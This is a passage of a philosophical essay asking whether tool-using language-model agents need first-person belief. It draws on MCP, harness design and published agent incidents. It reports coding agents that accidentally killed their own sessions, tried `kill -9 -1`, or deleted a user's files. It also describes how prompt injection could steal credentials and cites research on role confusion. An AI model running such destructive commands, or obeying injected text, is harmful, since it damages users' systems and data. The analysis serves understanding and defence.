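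The two copies went through the same computation, so the wiring alone explains why server 7 restarted in one case and server 8 in the other. But this doesn't refute Ninan. He can say that B tried to restart server 7, as A did, and restarted server 8 by accident. His principle also applies only if other things are equal, and the two copies were connected differently. The case of David and Susan is different because neither does anything by accident.

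Suppose that both copies write `fix server 7`, and that A's harness responds by restarting the server while B's alerts a human engineer. Both responses are sensible. Cappelen and Dever have a similar case, in which two executives each tell an assistant "win the race!" One assistant can only make his employer run and the other can only make his employer skip, so one executive runs and the other skips. Here wiring explains a difference that looks more like a difference in what the agents did. But Valente's version of Explanation survives, because it covers only agents who could both have performed the relevant action, and B had no way to restart anything.

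Susan can drop and roll too, but she sensibly doesn't. Suppose both copies have both tools, and A's `restart` goes to server 7 while B's goes to server 8. A should restart and B should alert the engineer. If their input text is identical, they will write the same call, and one of them will be wrong. B will choose differently only if something in its input differs, such as a line saying that `restart` restarts server 8. So when two agents have the same options and each chooses the one that suits its own position, the critics are right that wiring alone doesn't explain why they act differently.

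The variant with the missing tool points the same way. "B restarts server 7" was in B's action inventory, and B had the same information about the failure as A, but B did nothing about it. Torre would predict this and the bare inventory model would not. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a model may write a call because its training included many similar calls, and that the harness would run the call even if nothing in the text mentioned the tool. That is possible, so the tool doesn't strictly have to be listed in the text, but the listing is still the normal explanation of why A used the tool and B didn't.

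### What an essentialist can still say

A defender of first-person belief might say either that the copies with identical text have different beliefs, or that they have the same beliefs and one copy is wrong. Lewis's theory leads to the second answer. Each copy ascribes to itself the property of having a tool that restarts server 7, and only A has this property. Lewis argues that we ascribe beliefs to describe states of the head by their causes and effects, so two believers whose heads match exactly should have the same beliefs.

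Ninan points out that this argument isn't specifically about first-person belief. In Hilary Putnam's story, Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on a planet where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the oceans. Each says "Water contains hydrogen". The two are internally alike, but only Oscar is right. Many philosophers conclude that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings. Someone who accepts this can also say that A and B have different beliefs because their tools reach different servers.

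Robert Stalnaker holds a view of this kind about first-person beliefs, which Torre describes and criticises. Boris is in the basement and Albert is in the kitchen, and both know where both of them are. Boris unloads the washing machine and Albert loads the dishwasher. For Stalnaker, they may believe exactly the same things about the world, but their belief states differ, because a belief state has two parts:

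- Boris: ⟨Boris at 2 pm in the actual world; the worlds compatible with what he believes⟩
- Albert: ⟨Albert at 2 pm in the actual world; the same set of worlds⟩

On this view, the two copies have the same beliefs but are in different situations. An essentialist who accepts this can still hold that agents in the same belief state act alike. But the belief states of A and B then differ in which copy each is and what it is connected to. That is very close to what Cappelen and Dever call a difference in available actions.

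Torre's main objection to Stalnaker is that Boris might believe that Boris is in the basement without realising that he himself is Boris, and leave the washing machine alone. Whether or not he realises this, he is the same person at the same time, so the difference in how he acts must come from something about what he believes, not from his situation. Torre adds that Stalnaker can't consistently limit this explanation to a single person. If Boris's "I am in the basement" has a different content from his "Boris is in the basement", and Albert shares the content of the "I" belief, then Albert and Boris believe different things when each thinks that Boris is in the basement. Stalnaker's view would then lose the simple account of agreement that made it attractive.

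The objection about Boris applies to software as well. If we run A twice with the same wiring, once with `restart` in its text and once without, it will act differently, and its situation can't explain why. The added line may be "`restart` restarts server 7", which contains no first-person word. An essentialist can answer that a line in the list of A's own tools amounts to "I can restart server 7", whatever its wording. But a copy that has the same line in its text and no such tool in its harness will also write `restart`, and it will get an error message. At most, then, the first-person reading helps to explain why a copy writes the call instead of recommending that someone else restart the server, but not why the server restarts.

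## What the harness supplies when a language model uses tools

The example of the two copies and their two servers was invented. In working systems, engineers document what the harness fixes so that other engineers can connect their programs to it. Readers can use this documentation to check which facts about who acts, on what and for whom reach the model.

### An inventory of one tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. In its vocabulary, a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the part of the harness that connects to a server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool use, the client first asks the server for a list. Each tool on the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool takes. When the model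 picks a tool, the client sends a request in which only two parts come from the model:

- name: `get_weather`
- arguments: `location: "New York"`

Neither part identifies who is asking or for whom. The client has to attach its own name and version in a separate block of data, and it may attach credentials, which are passwords or tokens that prove what the caller is allowed to do. The model may also not be involved when the tool needs a fact about the user. In one of the standard's examples, the weather server responds to a call with a request for the user's GitHub username, and the client resends the call with the answer attached.

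Credentials can affect what the model reads, because a server may list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. That list is much like a written version of Cappelen and Dever's action inventory. The model can read which actions it can take, but not the credentials that permit them.

Role markers are labels that show roughly where each piece of the prompt came from. In OpenAI's Codex, according to Bolin, the labels are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant", in decreasing order of the weight the model should give them. Codex sends the working directory under "user", although no user typed it, and Anthropic has developers return tool output under "user" too. The "user" label therefore separates a message from the model's own messages, but it doesn't show that a person wrote it.

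Codex puts the path of the working directory in the prompt, and the model copies it into its calls, so a request to run `cat README.md` also contains `workdir` and the path. If the directory changes during a conversation, Codex adds a new message and leaves the old one in place, so the model has to use the latest. But the same path could exist on many machines, and the harness determines which one the command runs on.

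Credentials are the clearest case of wiring. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code that Claude had written ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials. An attacker could get the credentials by hiding instructions in something Claude read and persuading it to look at its own environment. Anthropic's engineers therefore moved the credentials out of reach. For Git, a program for storing and sharing code, they build the access token into the container's connection when the container starts, so Claude can send its changes to the shared copy without handling the token. For MCP tools, a vault holds the tokens. Claude's calls go through an intermediary program, which fetches the right token from the vault and passes on the request, so the harness never has the credentials either.

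| Item | What it settles | Text for the model, or wiring? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions, schemas | Which calls the model can make | Text |
| The code behind a tool | What a call does | Wiring |
| Role markers | Roughly who produced each piece of the prompt | Text |
| Call identifiers | Which result answers which call | Part of the conversation record from which the prompt is built |
| Working directory | Where in the file system a command runs | Text, which the model copies into the call |
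| Choice of machine | Whose files and programs the command affects | Wiring, if there is only one machine |
| Client name and version | Which program is asking | Wiring |
| Credentials | On whose authority the call runs | Wiring |

Engineers can change whether the harness or the model supplies a piece of information. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let a server connect one call to the next through a session identifier that the model never saw. The July 2026 version dropped this session identifier. A server that keeps track of a shopping basket now returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in every later call. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that this works better than the hidden session because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools.

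The identifier that moved into the text, however, is a name and not a phrase like "my basket". On a server that checks credentials, it is, in the standard's words, "a name, not a capability", so another agent that copied it should be refused. The same text then leads to different results for two agents because their credentials differ. If the server doesn't check credentials, any agent that has the string can fill the basket.

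### The call as a bee dance

The weather call doesn't specify which agent is to act, much as, according to Millikan, a bee's dance doesn't specify the hive. Changing "New York" to "Boston" changes the city, and changing `get_weather` to `send_email` changes the action, but no change to either part produces a call for some other agent to look up the weather. The agent goes unstated because the harness receives calls from only one conversation, so they always come from the same agent.

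If this explanation is right, engineers should have to state things exactly where they vary, and they do. An MCP server takes requests from many clients, so each request has to identify the client. In one of the standard's examples, a database tool that can run queries in several regions takes a `region` argument such as `us-west1`. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the standard recommends that the client prefix the name with something like a server identifier. Without the prefix, "search" refers to a different tool depending on which server receives the call, much as "here" refers to a different place depending on where the speaker is.

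When Anthropic let Claude work with several containers at once, the harness no longer fixed where each piece of work ran, so Claude had to decide. Anthropic describes this as harder than using a single shell and beyond its earlier models. Claude now had to represent which container it was using, but it could do so by naming the container, without any thought about itself.

It is less clear whether a tool call both describes and directs, as the bee dance does. The call functions as an order to the harness. By Millikan's rule, it also describes something, since a call to restart nginx can only do its job if nginx is on the machine. But nearly every order describes something in this sense, which is close to Artiga's complaint that Millikan's theory makes all representations both descriptive and directive.

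The next step of the loop gives a better reason to count the tool call as descriptive. Codex puts the call back into the prompt, followed by its result, and the model then uses the call as a record of what has happened so far. The same text first directs the harness and later informs the model. Human intentions, as Millikan describes them, do both at once, whereas the call does one after the other, for different consumers, which makes it more like Anscombe's grocery list. The record can also mislead, because if a person refuses permission for the command, the call stays in the transcript and only the result shows that the command didn't run.

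Millikan's theory also requires that signs of the same kind have been useful in the past. Natural selection provides this history for bees, and training can provide it for tool calls. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for a few common tools, including the shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact schemas. As a result, Claude uses these tools more reliably than a developer's own versions and recovers better from errors. Claude makes calls of this form because earlier ones led a harness to do something useful, which is very close to what Millikan requires.

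Most tool use, however, involves developer-written tools with schemas that may not have appeared in the model's training. This is probably not a serious problem. A bee can dance a direction that no bee has danced before, and the dance still has a meaning because the general rule relating dances to directions has a history. Similarly, a model trained on many schemas has learned a general way of turning a schema and a request into a call. The developer who writes the schema also writes the code that receives the call, so the consumer of the sign is designed to fit it.

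### A more literal kind of assistant

Cappelen and Dever's story about Semiramis resembles training even more closely than the one about the executive Jeeve Stobs and his assistants. Semiramis is a minor goddess who can put a beer on the table just by intending it, but can't do the same with a biscuit on the sideboard. She gets an electric shock whenever she forms an intention about biscuits, and ambrosia when she forms one about beer. In time she intends only what she can do, although she has no beliefs about her limits.

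Training with rewards could shape a model's tool calls in the same way. But a model's tools, unlike Semiramis's powers, change from one deployment to the next, so the model can't learn from training which ones it has now. It needs the list in the prompt, which provides the kind of information that Torre thought Susan was missing.

The harness is also more literal than Stobs's assistants, who go and look for whatever he names. If a weather call omits the city, the harness returns an error that names the missing argument, and Claude typically tries two or three times to correct the call before apologising. The model therefore has to specify the objects of its actions much more fully than Stobs does, but it doesn't have to specify the subject any more fully than he does.

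An engineer could also build a harness that requires every call to include the caller's own identification number and rejects any call with the wrong one. This harness would be like the god who won't help François until he believes "I am François". The model would then need some representation of itself to act, but only until the engineer removed the requirement.

### What "you" and "I" might be doing

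A sentence containing "I" can influence a tool call even if deleting it afterwards would not stop the call, because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. In Anthropic's weather example, the model writes "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" and then makes the call. Without that sentence, it might have written a different call or none. So the fact that deleting the sentence with "I" would not have stopped the restart in the earlier example is weaker evidence than it seems that the word had no effect.

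A defender of first-person belief can make a good case from how models are prompted and trained. Developers often begin a system prompt with "You are", and a model that follows the prompt has to apply the "you" to itself and not to the user. Training rewards whole runs, so if successful runs tend to contain sentences like "I will now run the tests" followed by a call that runs them, it rewards the sentences along with the calls. A model could have learned a single concept that connects the "you" in its instructions, the "I" in its own sentences and the calls it knows how to make. This would be a self-concept by Echeverri's standard and an active self-name by Millikan's.

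A concept of itself would help explain why a model writes a `restart` call instead of advising the user to restart the server. If the model understood "you can restart servers" as being about itself, it would have a reason to write the call.

However, a simpler explanation fits the same behaviour. The model may have learned that when a request matches a listed tool, a call to that tool comes next, and that a sentence with "I" often comes before the call. If so, the sentence and the call have a common cause, and the model needs no concept that links them. Successful runs look the same under both explanations, so telling them apart requires changing something.

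### Experiments on roles and self-descriptions

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports experiments on how language models keep track of who wrote what. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect the role. Because the words were the same every time, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers found that writing style affects the same internal features as the tags, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. If outside text imitates the style of another role, the model represents it as having that role and gives it the corresponding authority.

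This is compatible with the internal mark that Li and colleagues found, because they kept the text constant, so differences in style could not obscure the effect of the role. Together, the results suggest that a model treats text as its own partly because of the harness's label and partly because of the text's style. Millikan could assume that other people's thoughts don't appear in a person's head, but other people's text does appear in a model's prompt, and the model can mistake its source. A forged message may change what the model requests, but it doesn't change the credentials, because the intermediary program still attaches the same account's token.

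Other experiments have changed the self-description. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked under a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, or under an edited one that made it concise, decisive and quick to act. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the responses on qualities such as thoroughness and bias towards action. There were four conditions:

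- the original description, with no memory of earlier training interactions
- the edited description, with no such memory
- the edited description, with memory built up while it was in force
- the original description restored, with that memory kept

After the original description was restored, the traits from the edited version remained elevated, and the responses fit the restored description much less well. So at least in this system, the description in the prompt mattered less than the agent's accumulated memory. But the experiment provides little evidence about self-concepts. Telling a model that it is decisive is a way of telling it to be decisive, so the edit changed the instructions as well as the description. The test also scored the manner of the responses, not the use of tools.

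*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) measures whether an agent's account of itself stays the same. The researchers gave a model a prompt with an agent's attributes, asked repeatedly for a description of the agent, and calculated how far each description had moved from the first. The measure was cosine distance, which compares two texts after turning each into a list of numbers:

- drift at step t = 1 − (d₀ · dₜ) / (|d₀| |dₜ|), where d₀ and dₜ are the lists for the first description and the one at step t

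The drift is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Other tests varied how much memory support the agent had and checked whether strong or weak corrective prompts could return it to its original description after a disturbance. These tests measure how stable the description is, but an agent could lose track of it and still make the right tool calls.

The best template for a decisive experiment is *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models can stand in for the participants in psychology studies. It uses four system prompts with identical task instructions. One has no description of the participant, and the others add a role, then demographic details, then a life story. Any difference in the results must come from the description, since nothing else in the prompt changes.

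None of these experiments removes the self-description while the agent's tools stay fixed. Such an experiment could give one model the same task, tool list, harness and credentials under four prompts:

- "You are an operations agent. You can restart servers."
- "Unit 12 is an operations agent. Unit 12 can restart servers."
- "The `restart` tool restarts a server."
- no text except the task and the tool list

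Half of the runs would let the model write a sentence before its call, and the other half would make it start with the call. The researchers would record whether the model called the tool, got the arguments right, or only gave advice. If the model succeeds 80 percent of the time with the first prompt, detecting a fall to 75 percent would take about 1,100 runs per prompt (at the 5 percent significance level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size). The experiment should also include tasks that depend on who did what, such as finishing a job when the prompt contains another agent's notes. Millikan's account suggests that the wording should matter little for the simple restarts and more for the tasks with notes.

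If the wording made no difference, a defender of first-person belief could still reply that training had put the self-concept in the model itself, where no change of prompt can remove it. As the model carries out a simple restart, the researchers could test this by editing the internal mark that Li and colleagues located and comparing the effect with that of an equally large edit elsewhere. If only the first edit disrupted the tool call, a self-representation would be guiding tool use in that model. To find out whether a model *needs* one, they could train two copies on the same successful runs, after deleting every first-person sentence and every "you are" from one copy's training data. This test would still be imperfect, because both copies would already have learned from a vast amount of human writing full of "I".

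### Which thing is the agent

Whether the harness's contribution counts as the agent's own depends on what the agent is, and engineers don't agree on that. Bolin calls the harness "our agent", so in his usage the agent takes the user's request, consults the model and carries out the tool calls. Anthropic calls Claude and its harness together the "brain", and the containers and tools the "hands".

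Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that the difficulty is more than verbal. They think that anything we call an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings and recognisable as the same agent later. If a model answers a single prompt without tools or memory, it is unclear what would distinguish the agent from the model, the prompt or the situation the prompt describes. Several agents can run on the same model. Adding the conversation history makes the answers more consistent, but the continuity then depends on whoever decides what to keep in the history. Perrier and Bennett say that a body and a unified mind settle such questions for people, and that stable institutions such as the law settle them for companies.

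If the agent is the model, meaning the trained network, then everything that connects a call to a particular server happens outside the agent. One network can serve many conversations at once, with calls going to many machines, and nothing in it is tied to any one of them. It would also be odd to ask which server the agent restarted, since the answer would be every server restarted in any of those conversations.

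If the agent is one running copy, meaning the network processing one conversation, then the agent includes more. The copy has the tool list, the role markers and the working directory, along with any self-concept that guides its calls. The choice of machine and the credentials are still outside it. This copy is in the same position as Stobs, so the old doubt about him, that perhaps he only gets others to act, applies to it too.

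If the harness counts as part of the agent, the agent includes the program that sends each call to its container, but not the credentials. It is also less like a person with a body, because Anthropic's harness doesn't detect whether it is connected to a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator, and one agent can pass its sandboxes and tools to another.

If we also count the containers, the vault and the intermediary program as parts of the agent, all the wiring is inside it, like a person's nerves. This larger agent has something close to the label "R" in Cappelen and Dever's robot. The intermediary receives a token associated with the session and uses it to look up the credentials. Only the token has that job, so it is a reasonable candidate for a self-representation by Molyneux and Teller's test, which looks for one label with a special role in producing action. The model never reads the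 token, and the lookup fully explains why a call reaches one account and not another, so a belief "this is my account" would add nothing to the explanation.

Even these parts may change during a long task. If the harness crashes, a new one uses the session's identifier to fetch the log of events and continues from the last event. If a container fails, the harness reports an error and Claude can ask for a replacement. The session lasts through these changes, so it may meet Perrier and Bennett's demand for something we can recognise later. But its log can't do anything without a model and a harness to use it, so it is better treated as evidence that two stretches of work belong to one agent than as the agent itself.

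If the agent is only the trained network or a running copy of it, someone who thinks action needs first-person belief could deny that there is any action to explain, because a running copy only writes text. If the agent also includes the harness, there is a much better case for calling the server restart the agent's action, but then lookups and connections inside the agent determine which server and which account are involved. If a first-person belief helps to explain why the model made the call at all, it does so in the running copy, and so inside the agent, unless the agent is just the trained network.

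## Agents that are among the objects they act on

An agent that restarts nginx can't stop itself by mistake, because it isn't an nginx process. But suppose a user asks a coding agent to "stop all the Node processes", and the agent's harness runs on Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The agent lists the machine's processes, finds six called `node`, and stops all six, including its own harness. The session ends, and the user never gets a reply.

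This invented example is close to Perry's pursuit of a messy shopper who turned out to be himself. The main difference is that Perry's ignorance kept him from doing what he set out to do, whereas the agent succeeds. It acts on itself without any belief about itself, and lacks only a reason to leave one process running.

### Accidents on record

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two trials in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accidentally ended its own session. The agent wanted to stop a script whose name contained `fly_pipeline`, so it stopped every process whose command line contained that text. The researchers had started the agent with the whole task prompt on its command line, and the prompt mentioned the script, so the agent's own process matched too.

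One of the commands began `kill $(ps aux | grep fly_pipeline | grep -v grep | awk '{print $2}')`. The part in brackets lists the processes, keeps the lines that contain `fly_pipeline`, drops any that contain `grep`, and picks out the process numbers for `kill` to stop. Programmers routinely drop the `grep` lines because `grep`, the program doing the search, has the search text on its own command line and would otherwise find itself. So the command already excluded one searcher from its own results, and it did so by name, with nothing like "I". Adding `grep -v claude` would probably have saved the session in the same way.

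The accident is also less like Perry's than it looks. Perry really was making a mess, but the harness wasn't running the fly pipeline and only had the pipeline's name in its prompt. A careful reader of the list of matches could have seen that one line belonged to a coding agent, without knowing whose agent it was. The invented Node case is harder because the harness does belong on the list.

In other accidents the agent's command affects too much. Schmalbach, a developer who sells a coding-agent product, reports that an OpenAI model tried to run `kill -9 -1`, though the command never executed. On Linux it forcibly stops nearly every process the account has permission to stop. The process that makes the request is not stopped, but here that would normally be the shell, so a harness running the agent under the same account would still have stopped. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories: the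 rm -rf incident* describes a deletion in which a Mac user lost years of project files and family photos. It also left Claude Code unable to reach its own backend. Recognising that some of what it was deleting was its own would have led the agent to protect only the least important part of what the user lost.

An agent can also target the right process and still stop itself. *Bugfix*, a user's post offering a patch for Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes one such fault on Windows. Several of the tool's processes share a console group, so an interrupt meant for one reaches them all. When someone stops a development server, part of the tool exits too, the window reloads, and the current task ends. The fault lies in how the processes are grouped and involves no mistaken identity.

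Agents may also fail to recognise what they have written. In another trial from the neuroscience study, an agent with a different harness was stuck for 82 minutes at a terminal that showed a line of code. At first it described the screen as a script's output. Later it suggested that the terminal might still be in a heredoc, which is a way of typing a file's contents into the shell. If so, the agent had typed the line itself.

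Edits to files could cause more trouble. Suppose an agent introduces a bug while editing a file, and the harness later replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary that omits the edit. If the agent then runs `git diff`, it sees what changed but not who changed it, so it may conclude that the user made the edit and leave the bug in place. The commit history might not help either, because Git labels each commit with the name in the machine's settings, which is often the user's.

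### Whether the accidents show a need

An essentialist can say that the agent in the Node case needed the belief "one of these processes is mine", and that Bermúdez's premises describe this kind of failure. Cappelen and Dever think their opponents turn to such cases too often. They complain that when they answer an argument that doesn't involve mistaken identity, the opponent asks what they would say if it did. They grant, for the sake of argument, that confusion about identity affects the explanation of action in interesting ways, but François and their other examples involve no such confusion.

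François may have no belief about whether he is François, and Cappelen and Dever think this is common. People act on beliefs about the hands they see in front of them without considering whose hands those are, because we aren't built to raise the question unless something prompts it.

Cappelen and Dever have a good reply to the claim that action is impossible without first-person belief, since the agent stopped six processes without one. Nor was the agent confused in the way their opponents imagine. It didn't falsely believe that the harness belonged to someone else, because it had no belief about whose harness it was. Cappelen and Dever describe this lack of belief as harmless in François. Here it did harm because the agent, unlike a person switching off all the lights in a building, was one of the things its task covered.

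Even so, the missing belief need not be first-personal. Suppose the harness is process 4312, and the user wants the agent to stop the Node processes and then restart an app. The belief "if process 4312 stops, nobody will restart the app" gives the agent a reason to leave 4312 running, without mentioning the agent or "I". But the agent may have trouble arriving at this belief. If there is only one harness on the machine, the agent can find it by name. If two more copies are running for other users, as processes 4408 and 4501, the process list contains three entries that look the same. The agent is then in much the same position as Lewis's gods, since a complete description of the machine doesn't settle which entry is its own.

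### A rule, a number and a command

An engineer could program the harness to refuse any command that would stop process 4312. That is the harness's own process, whose number it can get from the operating system, as any program can. The model gains no belief from this rule unless the harness returns an error message explaining the refusal.

Such a rule is hard to enforce by reading commands, because a command like `kill $(pgrep -f fly_pipeline)` contains no process numbers until the shell has run the part in brackets. It is more reliable to remove the agent's ability to do the damage, for example by running its commands under an account that cannot stop the harness or in a container that cannot reach it. Schmalbach proposes a restart tool that takes no target, with a supervisor program that maps the agent's request to the one job the agent owns. Anthropic's shell tool already works like this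 when the model sends `restart: true`, because the call can reach only the agent's own shell.

These measures replace a belief with built-in safeguards, and they work well as long as the agent should never stop itself. If the user wants everything on the machine to stop, a protected agent can't finish the job, and someone else has to stop the harness.

The engineer could instead put the process number in the prompt, in one of several ways:

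- "Do not stop process 4312."
- "Process 4312 is running this session."
- "Your process is 4312."

"Do not stop process 4312" doesn't mention the agent, so to the model it is much like any other instruction about a process. It means the same thing to every reader, so if it reached a copy whose harness is process 4408, that copy would protect 4312 and stop itself. "Process 4312 is running this session" adds a belief about the session, and the model has to infer that its task will end if the session does. The word "this" probably causes little trouble, because the model sees only one conversation.

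Telling a model "Your process is 4312" helps only if the model already connects "your" with itself. On Molyneux and Teller's account, the sentence would link the file on process 4312 to the Designated Agent file, which must already exist. The model also has to take "your process" to mean the harness, even though the harness is neither the trained network nor the shell.

The sentence might work for a simpler reason. A model may have learned from its training text not to stop a process whose number follows the words "your process". To tell these explanations apart, researchers could put "Your process is 4312" in a log of messages between two other agents and give the model no other reason to spare that process. A model that relied only on the association would still tend to spare it, while a model that kept track of whom "your" addresses would not. Keeping track of this would be good evidence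 that the model has something like Millikan's active self-name.

The number can also go out of date. If the harness crashes and a new one resumes the session, the prompt may still contain 4312, and the operating system may later give that number to an unrelated process.

An engineer can give every copy of an agent the same instruction by using a command that returns the caller's own process number. In the usual Linux shells, `$$` stands for the process number of the shell that reads it, and `$PPID` for the number of the process that started that shell. These are indexicals in Kaplan's sense, since the text is the same everywhere and a fixed rule determines the number from the shell that reads it. If each copy's harness starts its own shell directly, `echo $PPID` might print 4312 for one copy and 4408 for another.

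The model doesn't have to see the process ID. It can write a command that finds the Node processes, excludes `$PPID`, and stops the rest. The shell then determines what the indexical `$PPID` refers to. At most, the model needs to believe that whatever started the shell is keeping the task going, which is a belief about how two programs are related. It might not need even that belief if it writes `$PPID` out of habit, as programmers write `grep -v grep`. Recent versions of `pkill`, a Linux program that stops processes by name, have an `--ignore-ancestors` option that spares whatever started the command, whatever started that, and so on. A command that uses this option doesn't need to contain a process ID.

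An agent can easily choose the wrong indexical, though. `$$` is the closest thing the shell has to "I", but it refers to the shell, so an agent that spared only `$$` when stopping processes would also stop the harness.

So the rule adds no belief to the model, and the command adds at most one, about how the shell and the harness are related. Only the prompt with "your" relies on a first-person belief, which the model must already have. This is strong evidence that an agent on the list can avoid stopping itself without thinking of itself as "I". It is weaker evidence about agents that have to deal with themselves in ways no engineer foresaw, because each of these remedies depends on someone having anticipated the problem.

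### Salje's third god

The essentialist's diagnosis also leaves out half of what the agent was missing. Salje (2019, *The Essential Non-Indexical*) argues that agents need non-indexical ways of thinking about themselves too. She adds a third god to Lewis's two. This god can think "I", but she can't make sense of any thought of the form "I am *that* one", where "that one" is a name, a description or anything else that others could also use to think of her. She knows everything else that this limitation allows.

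Salje first asks what this god could come to believe about herself on good grounds. Some ways of learning about myself can't give me information about anyone else. If I feel from the inside that someone's legs are crossed, they are mine. Testimony is different, because a therapist who tells me that I am bored may be reading from another client's file. So when I learn something about myself from testimony, I rely on identifying myself as the person described, which I could get wrong, and the third god can't make such identifications.

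This wouldn't keep her from every belief that people normally form in this way. People learn their eye colour from mirrors or from each other only because of how they are built. If the colour were on the inside of the retina, each of us might see our own and nobody else's. Being prime minister is different, in Salje's view, because it depends on public recognition. Salje compares it to recognising a five-pound note, which requires knowing both what the note is like and that things like that count as five-pound notes in Britain. The public rule describes the note by features that anyone can check. If I knew the note only through some private channel, I couldn't tell that the features I was aware of were the ones in the rule.

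The same goes for being a plumber, a woman or French, so the third god can't properly believe any of these things about herself. She might still act on a gut feeling, for example by ticking a box on a passport form. But Salje thinks badly grounded beliefs don't last, and only lasting ones can support the coherent patterns of action involved in a career, a family or public office. This claim, the essential non-indexical thesis, is limited to patterns of action tied to social identity. Salje presents it as an addition to the essential indexical thesis rather than an objection to it.

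The agent that stops its own harness is more like the third god than like Lewis's two. It will write "I'll stop the Node processes", so if it has any first-person thoughts, it has that one. It lacks the link between "I" and process 4312, the same kind of link that Perry lacked in the supermarket. These cases show that lacking a link between two ways of thinking of oneself can cause mistakes, and they are equally good evidence for the importance of each of those ways.

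Salje's distinction between sources also applies to the difference between being told a process number and getting it from `$PPID`. "Your process is 4312" is testimony, and if the harness puts that line in the wrong conversation, it can go wrong in the same way as the therapist's remark. `$PPID` can only refer to the parent of the shell that reads it, but its value is still the number that every other program uses for the harness.

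The command `whoami` may cause some trouble for Salje. It returns the name of the account that the caller is running under, such as `deploy`. Being `deploy` is a status that administrators confer and other programs recognise, much like holding an office. But the agent learns it from a source that normally reports only on whoever is using it, and the answer is already in its public form. Salje could reply that this is still testimony, because the operating system is reading from a record that might be wrong, and that reply seems fair. The claim that badly grounded beliefs don't last is easier to doubt, at least for software, because training can give a model a lasting self-description without giving it any grounds for that description.

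### What models say about themselves

The most detailed evidence of this comes from *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026), which traces models' statements about themselves back to the text that produced them. The study uses two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers have published both the training text and versions of the models from different stages of training. It covers 66 versions from the main phase of training, three later stages of OLMo 2, and about 90,000 responses to 40 test items. The models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

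Statements in which an AI denies being conscious were nearly absent from the text used in the main training phase, which contained about 4 trillion tokens. They were common in the example dialogues that developers chose for the next phase, which contained only about 0.6 billion. After training on the dialogues, the models spoke as an AI by default. A further stage, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, suppressed most of the remaining claims to be conscious. Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better as evidence than the claims would have been. Šekrst also cites a 2026 survey by DeTure, covering 115 models in 4,595 conversations, which found that such denials are stable. A model's account of itself can therefore be very stable without being based on self-knowledge.

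Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a statement as evidence of what it reports. It must be about the machine that produced it, and it must depend on the state it describes. Statements from models that have just finished the main phase of training fail the first condition. When Šekrst asked the fully trained model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. When Šekrst asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had AI-style content. So the model could write as a machine, but it didn't when asked about itself.

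The chat template, the set of markers that shows whose turn it is to speak, affected how models described themselves more than any other factor, including the wording of the questions. Without it, the models mostly went back to behaving as they had before the later training. Whether a model applies "your" in "Your process is 4312" to itself may therefore depend on markers that the harness adds. A harness normally adds them, so the model may make the connection reliably in practice, but the connection would then depend partly on the format of the conversation. This would also fit the finding of Li and colleagues that most models couldn't tell which messages were their own.

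Šekrst warns that much larger models with more training may behave differently. Questions about consciousness are also a poor guide to whether an agent can find its own process, because it can check the process number. The output of `echo $PPID` meets both of Šekrst's conditions because it is about the shell that ran the command and depends on which process started that shell. An agent may therefore report unreliably on its inner life and still find out which process it must not stop.

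### Agents that never learned "I"

Language models have read so much human writing that it is hard to tell whether they needed a self-concept or just picked one up from the text. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoid this problem by training agents that have never seen human language. Two agents cooperate on a task in which each can observe only its own state but needs to know the other's. They can communicate only by sending tokens from a set of seven, over episodes of ten steps. Nothing in their design represents the agent itself, they have no word for "I", and the training doesn't reward them for modelling themselves.

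The agents developed messages that mainly carry information about the sender's own state. Wu and Xiao call these messages indexical, and they are in Kaplan's sense, because the same token sent by the other agent would be about that agent's state. But the messages don't need a symbol for the sender, because with only two agents the receiver always knows who sent them.

Wu and Xiao's main finding is that agents learned to detect when the environment's echo of a message didn't match what they had meant to send. Each agent's echo was labelled as its own, so the agent didn't have to work out which message it had sent. Wu and Xiao therefore also tested a version in which both agents' messages come back in random order without labels. There, an agent has to find its own message by comparing what arrives with what it remembers sending. If the tokens were equally common, the partner would send the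 same one about one time in seven, which could hide an error.

As another control, Wu and Xiao fed an agent tokens that it had sent in a different episode. These tokens have the same overall pattern as a real echo but no connection to what the agent just sent, so they help show whether the agent is comparing what it receives with what it sent. Wu and Xiao conclude that the ability comes from the echo, and that one would not have predicted it from the task or the agents' design.

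This is a simple kind of self-monitoring, and the agents are far simpler than a coding agent. But it suggests that an agent needs a record of what it sent, and a way to compare that record with what it finds, to recognise its own output. The agent that mistook its own edit for the user's was able to use the word "I". It made the mistake because the harness had dropped the record of the edit from the conversation.

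## Pengi, deictic codes and representation relative to the agent

A list of processes identifies each one by number and doesn't mark which is the coding agent's own harness, so the agent can stop its harness. An agent that represented things only by their part in its current activity would never need such a list. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program built on this idea. Chapman later recalled in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that until the mid-1980s, AI researchers assumed that activity comes from making and carrying out plans. Agre and Chapman accepted that people make plans, but thought that people also constantly decide what to do now, and that simple machinery can do this without a model of the world.

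### How Pengi chooses a move

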